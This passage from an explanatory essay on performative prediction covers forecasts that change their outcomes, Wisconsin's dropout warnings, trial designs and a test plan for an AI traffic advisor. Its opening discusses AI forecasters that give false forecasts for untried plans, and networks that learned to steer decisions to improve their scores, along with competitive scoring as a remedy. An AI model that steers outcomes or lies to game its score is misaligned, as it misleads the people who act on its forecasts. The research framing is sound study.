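Suppose one AI tells the lie about plan A and the other is honest. The manager uses the more favourable forecast for each plan, so she chooses A. The honest AI's expected squared error is 0.25 and the liar's is 0.34, a difference of 0.09 in the honest AI's favour. Hudson proves that when both AIs know the true probabilities, in every equilibrium the manager gets an honest forecast for the best plan and chooses that plan. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

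The method is less reliable while the AIs are still learning. If one wrongly gave plan B a 90% chance of success, it would score very badly, but only after the manager had chosen B. Two AIs with the same false information also can't correct each other. And the user has to describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about restaurants without saying what they would order, so the forecast can still influence the choice of meal.

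Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision maker. When training rewarded a network for steering the choice of action, its predictions for the chosen actions became very accurate, but its accuracy across all eight fell sharply after an initial rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision maker's results both kept improving. Competitive scoring also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. These results are encouraging, but the experiment deliberately gave the networks a direct way to learn steering, and a language model might learn it less visibly.

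### Evidence from language models

Researchers have observed learning algorithms exploiting their influence on outcomes in simple simulations, but the idea that a deployed language model would publish a false forecast to improve its score remains theoretical. Current training may not encourage forecasters to do this. A model can't improve its score by influencing the outcome if the outcome is settled before the model makes its forecast, or before anyone sees that forecast.

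To steer an outcome deliberately, an AI forecaster would also need a good idea of how readers will respond. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), four language models predicted how much conversations with an AI would change people's beliefs. Gemini and Llama overestimated the changes, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek underestimated them. In the hardest condition, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.18 to 0.34. Current models are much more capable than these four, so the result is weak evidence about what they can do.

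A model can also become easier to predict without steering anyone. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested language models after training them to predict their own behaviour. On one test of decision-making, their descriptions of themselves became more accurate, but so did a prediction based only on how other models behaved. The training had made the models more typical, which explained part of the apparent gain in self-knowledge. The predictions therefore improved partly because the behaviour they described had changed. That change was a side effect of training and doesn't show that the models sought it.

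Live forecasting gives AI systems more opportunity to influence what they predict. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) cites benchmarks that test models on future events, including one that uses real prediction markets. A model that trades in those markets can move prices that other people see before the event. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market's equilibrium forecast is close to self-consistent if every trader has little weight in it. That result would not apply to a model that ran thousands of accounts and learned from their combined profit.

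## What the cases share and how such models should be evaluated

A crowding screen, a sepsis alert and an AI forecaster can all change what they predict, but a test that works for one can give misleading results for another. The table compares the main cases on the points that matter most for testing. The last row adds a system that alerted Wisconsin schools to students who might not graduate.

| Prediction | Who responds | Effect on the outcome | Speed | Do responders affect one another? | Retraining on the results |
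|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crowding | Passengers | Self-negating | Minutes | Yes, by filling cars | Weekly, in Chiltern's case |
| Road travel times | Drivers | Mostly self-negating | Minutes | Yes, through congestion | Continuous |
| Election odds | Voters | Disputed | Weeks | Yes, through the result | Rare |
| Sepsis alert | Doctors and nurses | Self-negating if treatment works | Hours | Little | Occasional |
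| Poor prognosis in intensive care | Doctors and families | Self-fulfilling | Days | Little | Occasional |
| Epidemic projection | Governments and the public | Self-negating | Days to weeks | Yes, through infection | Frequent |
| Traffic tip for AI agents | AI agents | Varies with the wording | A day | Yes, through congestion | None |
| Dropout warning | School staff | Self-negating if help works | Years | Possibly, through shared staff time | Yearly |

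Whether a prediction fulfils or negates itself depends more on what people do with it than on its subject. Fybish and Susnjak contrast a readmission model whose predictions negate themselves with a mortality model whose predictions fulfil themselves. One hospital could use the same records for both.

The risks of retraining also depend on the direction of the effect. Retraining may make a self-negating model's forecasts swing, or remove the errors that would have revealed a self-fulfilling model's harm. How soon outcomes are known limits which tests are possible. Google could compare one day's traffic with the next, but Wisconsin had to wait nearly five years to learn whether an eighth-grade student had graduated on time.

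### Three questions behind one accuracy score

An evaluator can ask three different things about a forecast that people act on:

- Was it right about the world it helped to make?
- Was it right about what would have happened if nobody had acted on it?
- Did publishing it improve outcomes?

Suppose a model gives each of 100 students a 30% chance of dropping out, and the school's staff see the forecast. Any of the following could then be true:

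| Dropouts if staff had not seen it | Actual dropouts | Right about the resulting world? | Right about the world without action? | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 30 | 15 | No | Yes | 15 fewer dropouts |
| 15 | 30 | Yes | No | 15 more dropouts |
| 15 | 15 | No | No | None |

The school's records show only how many students actually dropped out. If 30 did, the forecast looks perfectly calibrated, but it may have led teachers to give up on 15 students who would otherwise have stayed. If 15 did, the forecast looks twice as high as it should have been, but it may have kept 15 students in school. Records from more students would give a more precise estimate of the actual dropout rate, but not of what the rate would have been without the forecast.

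Boeken and colleagues make a similar distinction for forecasts that give an outcome for each possible action. An observationally correct forecast matches the outcomes people observe, while a counterfactually correct one matches what each action would lead to. They prove that a strictly proper scoring rule singles out the observationally correct forecasts, provided the forecast doesn't influence which action people take. This guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual correctness. Nobody can use records to detect a false figure for an action that is never taken, as with the manager's untried plan in the previous section.

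What a forecast should match depends on its use:

| Case | What the forecast should match | What to count when judging its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | The load after passengers have read it | Crowding on every train, including the alternatives |
| Roads | Travel times after drivers have rerouted | Everyone's travel time, with or without the app |
| Elections | The result | Turnout, and any change of winner |
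| Sepsis | Risk without treatment | Deaths and unnecessary antibiotics |
| Intensive care | The chance of recovery if treatment continues | Survival and later disability |
| Epidemics | Deaths under each possible response | Deaths and the harm from restrictions |
| Dropout | The chance of graduating without extra help | Graduations |

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that institutions should judge a model only by its effects, compared with what they were doing before. They are right about the comparison, because a sepsis alert can be better than no alert and still be no faster than a simple checklist. But effects alone are too narrow a test, because an exaggerated epidemic warning might have good effects. An institution can approximate a world without the model by withholding its output from some people or places, although De Unánue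 and Sobrino say that nobody can observe such a world once the model is in use.

### Six designs and their weak points

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Hidden forecasts and outcomes | Can't measure the effect of publishing |
| Randomising individuals | People who see the forecast and people who don't | Interference |
| Randomising groups or places | Schools, wards or towns with and without it | Few groups, and effects that cross boundaries |
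| Switchback experiment | Periods with and without it | Effects that build slowly or outlast a period |
| Comparison across a threshold | Cases just above and just below a cutoff | Covers only cases near the cutoff |
| Before-and-after study | The time before launch and the time after | Anything else that changed |

Silent running, in which the model's predictions are not shown to users, usually takes the fewest resources. It suits a sepsis model fairly well, although doctors still treat patients they suspect have sepsis. Crowding forecasts are poorly suited to this method because a forecast that is accurate while hidden can become wrong once passengers act on it.

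Randomising groups keeps people who affect one another together, but it makes estimates much less precise. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a US trial of a school early warning system. The Institute of Education Sciences published the trial, which randomised 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students. After a year, slightly fewer students in the schools with the system were chronically absent, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades.

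The trial's 38,000 students provided less information than 38,000 independent students would have, because students at one school share teachers and a neighbourhood. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per school and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between schools. With m at about 520 and ρ at 0.05, the divisor is about 27, which leaves the equivalent of about 1,400 independent students. A year was also too short to see whether more students graduated.

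A switchback trial avoids that loss by comparing a whole system with itself at different times, as Google did from day to day. It misleads if the response takes time to settle. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, replacing the warning with travel times shortened trips only after the first morning. When the warning replaced travel times, trips took 100 minutes on the first morning and later averaged 91 to 96. A trial that swapped the messages daily might have shown almost no difference between them, although the lasting difference was about 20 minutes. Longer periods between swaps would help, as would analysing the first days of each period separately.

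Before-and-after studies are the easiest to run but the least trustworthy, because other things can change between the two periods. Some of the sepsis studies, for example, spanned a pandemic or compared different seasons. Adding a site that never introduced the model helps, because a new season or a change in policy would usually affect both sites.

### When the control group benefits too

Randomising individuals normally gives the most reliable comparison, because chance makes the two groups alike. It fails when one group's behaviour changes the other's results.

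Suppose 1,000 commuters drive on a highway that takes 20 + h/50 minutes when h cars use it, so each trip takes 40 minutes. An app can suggest a detour that always takes 35 minutes. To test it, the company sends a random half of the drivers on the detour. Only 500 cars remain on the highway, which now takes 30 minutes.

| Drivers sent on the detour | Their trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip | Average trip |
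|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 40 |
| Half | 35 | 30 | 32.5 |
| All | 35 | – | 35 |

The advice saved the drivers who received it five minutes and saved the control group ten. Because the trial compares only the resulting times, 35 minutes and 30, its estimate is that the advice lengthens trips by five minutes. Giving the advice to everyone would shorten them by five minutes. In the earlier Braess example, the same kind of comparison erred in the other direction, showing a large benefit from an app that slowed traffic down.

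Giving the advice to everyone on randomly chosen days would produce the correct comparison, 35 minutes against 40. Randomly choosing one of two towns to get the advice would also work, but only if the towns had separate highways. If 500 commuters from each town shared one highway, the comparison would again be 35 against 30.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, express the problem as

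E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))].

The left side is the average outcome for person i, who has features x, if everyone gets the new model's predictions. The right side is the average outcome if only person i's prediction changes. When half the drivers take the detour, a driver in the control group still gets no advice but arrives ten minutes sooner.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

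Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and race, to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Schools received a list of their students twice a year, as The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports. The list labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk, and the department recommended helping the high-risk students first. About 11% of students were labelled high risk.

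Perdomo and colleagues checked the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students. On-time graduation rates were 97% in the low-risk group, 83% in the moderate-risk group and under 70% in the high-risk group. The system ranked students well (AUC 0.80) but was badly calibrated, because students graduated more often than it predicted.

Successful warnings would also produce more graduates than predicted, but that effect is too small to explain the whole gap. Among students who graduated 80% of the time, the system gave White students about a 35% chance of graduating and other students about 60%. These predictions were too low by about 45 and 20 percentage points, while the warnings probably raised graduation by 12 points at most. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped White students before others at equal risk.

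To measure the effect of the warnings, Perdomo and colleagues compared students on either side of the cutoffs. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each student's predicted chance and applied the high-risk label if the total was below 0.785. A student with a predicted chance of 75.4% was therefore high-risk and one with 75.6% was moderate-risk, although the two were practically alike. If the label brought useful help, graduation rates should jump at that point. The researchers fitted a straight line on each side,

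Y ≈ α + τH + β(u − 0.785) + γH(u − 0.785),

where Y is 1 for a student who graduated on time and 0 otherwise, u is the predicted chance plus the margin, and H is 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one. The size of the jump is τ. A similar comparison covered the cutoff between low and moderate risk.

| Change of label | Distance from the cutoff | Students | Change in graduation (points) | 95% confidence interval |
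|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 0.01 | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

All of these results are compatible with no effect. A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the estimate halves when students up to twice as far from the cutoff are included, although Perdomo and colleagues consider their conclusions largely insensitive to that distance. The students in this wider band differ more from one another, but there are almost twice as many of them, so 4.8 looks optimistic.

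The comparison seems sound. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, and students on the two sides had similar attendance, family income and racial background. The researchers included only districts where somebody logged in to the system at least once a year, but logging in doesn't show that anyone acted on a label.

The warnings may have done more for students with the lowest scores, who were far from the cutoff. The warnings may also have done less than the jump suggests. If counsellors moved time from moderate-risk to high-risk students, graduation rates might rise by 2.4 points in the high-risk group and fall by 2.4 in the moderate-risk group. The jump would then be 4.8 points even if the total number of graduates stayed the same.

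Nobody can tell why the effect was so small. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and didn't systematically record what the schools did. Schools may have offered high-risk students help that failed, or no extra help at all, and an AUC of 0.80 is compatible with either.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on data about schools and districts, and looked at the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk under each model. On-time graduation was 61% in the group chosen with individual data and 68% in the group chosen without it. They argue that help that raised each student's chance of graduating by five percentage points would produce as many extra graduates in one group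 as in the other. In a state with 65,000 students per grade, that would be about 360 extra graduates a year.

This assumes that help adds the same number of points for everyone. If it instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate on time, it would add 4.9 points in the individually chosen group and 4.0 in the other, so individual scores would make the help about a fifth more effective. Choosing by school would also miss struggling students in good schools, but it would be cheaper, and the state could spend the money on things that help a whole school, such as smaller classes.

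### How much influence does a forecaster have?

Wisconsin could rank its students accurately but seems to have had little influence on whether they graduated. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure such influence. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's data or behaviour that it could cause by changing its system:

P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

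The sum runs over N people. For each person u, z(u) describes their current behaviour, z_f(u) their behaviour if the firm took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Digital Platforms, Power and Work* explains that a traffic service with millions of users has more of this power than a small rival.

An investigator can't test every action a company could take, but the effect of any one action sets a lower limit on the company's power to change behaviour. In a study of search advertising that Hardt and colleagues use, an ad in the top slot got 0.0048 more clicks per view than it would have in the next slot, where the average was about 0.023. The search company could therefore change clicks on such ads by at least 21%. Applying the result to all users assumes that the ads one person sees don't affect what others click. Mendler-Dünner,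 Carovano and Hardt later built a browser extension that ran randomized experiments on the order of search results, so outsiders can measure this power without access to the company's systems.

A forecaster with little performative power also has little to gain by steering outcomes, including through the dishonest forecasts described in the previous section. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where P is performative power and L again measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in the data.

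Competition can reduce this power. In one theoretical model, neither of two firms offering equivalent services has any. Firms that collude, however, can have far more power together than any of them has alone. Rival AI advisors might have a similar joint effect without colluding, if the AI models behind them tend to make the same choices.

Power is different from harm, since a sepsis alert that halved deaths would have a great deal of power. The measure also averages the size of each person's change, so it would be high for an app that made two equal groups of drivers swap roads, even though traffic on each road would stay the same.

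### Estimating effects without an experiment

Some forecasters can't experiment freely. A bank, for example, can't assign interest rates at random to see who defaults. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues asked when ordinary records are enough to estimate how predictions affect outcomes. Their method trains a second model to predict the outcome from a person's features and the prediction made about them. The developer can then enter a different prediction and see how the expected outcome changes.

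The features usually determine the prediction exactly, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the outcome. Suppose the outcome is x + 0.5ŷ, where x is a feature and ŷ is the prediction, and the bank's model always predicts ŷ = 2x. Every outcome in the records then equals 2x. The records fit equally well whether the outcome depends only on the feature or only on the prediction, and more records of the same kind would not separate the two effects.

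Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three ways out:

- **The prediction includes some randomness.** Two people with the same features then get different predictions. A firm may already add such noise to protect privacy.
- **The prediction follows a more complex pattern than the direct effect of the features.** If ŷ were x² and the direct effect were known to be a straight line, any curve in the outcomes would have to come from the prediction.
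- **The prediction is a category.** The label changes abruptly at a cutoff while the students on either side hardly differ, as in Wisconsin.

Randomness requires the weakest assumptions. Relying on complexity is riskier, because a curve in the direct effect would look like an effect of the prediction. The method worked in tests on census data, but the researchers simulated the effects of the predictions. When none of the three conditions held, adding the prediction as an input made the second model worse at anticipating a new model's effects.

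Perdomo and colleagues tried this in Wisconsin, relying on the small differences between one year's model and the next. Adding the system's predictions to the other data raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. Either the predictions had no influence, or they varied too little for the method to detect any. The method also requires the developer to have kept the predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that public datasets rarely include them.

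### From a pilot group to everyone

Companies often try a new model on a small group before releasing it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a pilot can reveal when both the pilot group and the wider population react to the predictions. In the worst case, the two react in opposite ways. Drivers in San Francisco might trust a new routing app and make its forecasts come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area distrust it and make its forecasts wrong. Retraining on the pilot data would then make the model fit the pilot group better and everyone else worse.

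A pilot can mislead even if all drivers are alike, because an app that reroutes 1% of them barely changes the traffic it forecasts.

Rodemann and colleagues derive limits on how much worse a model can do outside the pilot. The limits grow with the share of people in the pilot who respond, so developers can safely conclude less from the data when the model changes more of it. To illustrate this, the researchers used records of 60,147 Germans who had lost their jobs. The records of 1,816 of them, or 3%, changed within 14 days. The researchers calculated with 95% confidence that the model's error on other job seekers would exceed its error on this group by at most 0.3. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this, and the 3% whose records changed accounted for the other 0.29. The limit is loose, since a forecaster who always says 50% has an error of only 0.69 on the same scale.

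The theory also assumes that the pilot group starts as a random sample, but people who volunteer to test an app aren't a random sample. Its advice is still useful. Developers should release the model they trained before anyone reacted, which has the tightest guarantee, and use later rounds to estimate how many people will respond. This model won't always be the most accurate, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

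This trade-off applies when developers don't know how their predictions changed the data. A company that randomly varies what people see also changes their behaviour, but it can learn from the change because it knows who saw what.

### A test plan for an AI advisor

Suppose a company wants to release an AI advisor that tells commuters when to leave and which route to take, and that some commuters will let AI agents act on the advice for them. The company could first run the advisor for a few weeks without showing anyone its advice, to measure how well it predicts traffic it hasn't influenced and to record travel times for later comparison. From the start, the company should store every forecast and message, along with the version of the model that produced it.

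It should then test whole populations of users, varying the share who get the advice, as Cornacchia and colleagues did in simulation. It would randomly assign towns to give the advice to none, half or all of their users, and in the towns assigned half, it would also pick those users at random. Comparing users within a town would show whether followers do better than their neighbours, and comparing towns would show whether traffic improves overall. These two results have opposite signs in the detour example.

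The number of towns limits what such a trial can detect. If average trip times differ between towns with a standard deviation of three minutes, a comparison of 20 towns with 20 others has a standard error of about 0.95 minutes, so it would probably fail to detect a one-minute reduction. Switching the advice on and off within each town, for weeks at a time, would remove lasting differences between towns from the comparison, so the trial could detect smaller effects.

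The company should also vary the message, for example by naming the quieter road, giving travel times, or adding that other drivers may switch. Because people and AI agents responded so differently to the warning in the two-road experiment, it needs to test with people, agents and mixtures of the two, and repeat the test when the agents move to a new model.

An average can hide who is made worse off. When half the drivers in the detour example get the advice, the average saving is 7.5 minutes, but those who follow it save five minutes and the other drivers save ten. If the detour runs through a village, its residents get the traffic and save no time. The company should report results separately for people who follow the advice, people who ignore it, people who never receive it and people who live along the affected roads. It should also break the results down by income and neighbourhood,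 since researchers saw the bias in Wisconsin's ranking only when they separated students by race.

After the launch, the company should still withhold the advice from some users, so that it can tell whether the advice continues to help. It could leave out whole towns or whole weeks, and rotate them so that no town goes without a proven benefit for long. Leaving out scattered individuals would not work, because they would drive in traffic that the advice had already changed. Before looking at any results, the company should publish which outcome it will measure and what result would make it withdraw the advisor.

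Other advisors need a different version of this plan. Hospital wards are a better unit than towns for testing one that recommends treatments, because patients rarely affect one another's outcomes but share doctors and nurses who may learn from the advice. No comparable trial is possible for an advisor that forecasts a national election, since there is only one electorate. Its developer could test different formats on volunteers, but that wouldn't show whether the published forecast had changed the result.
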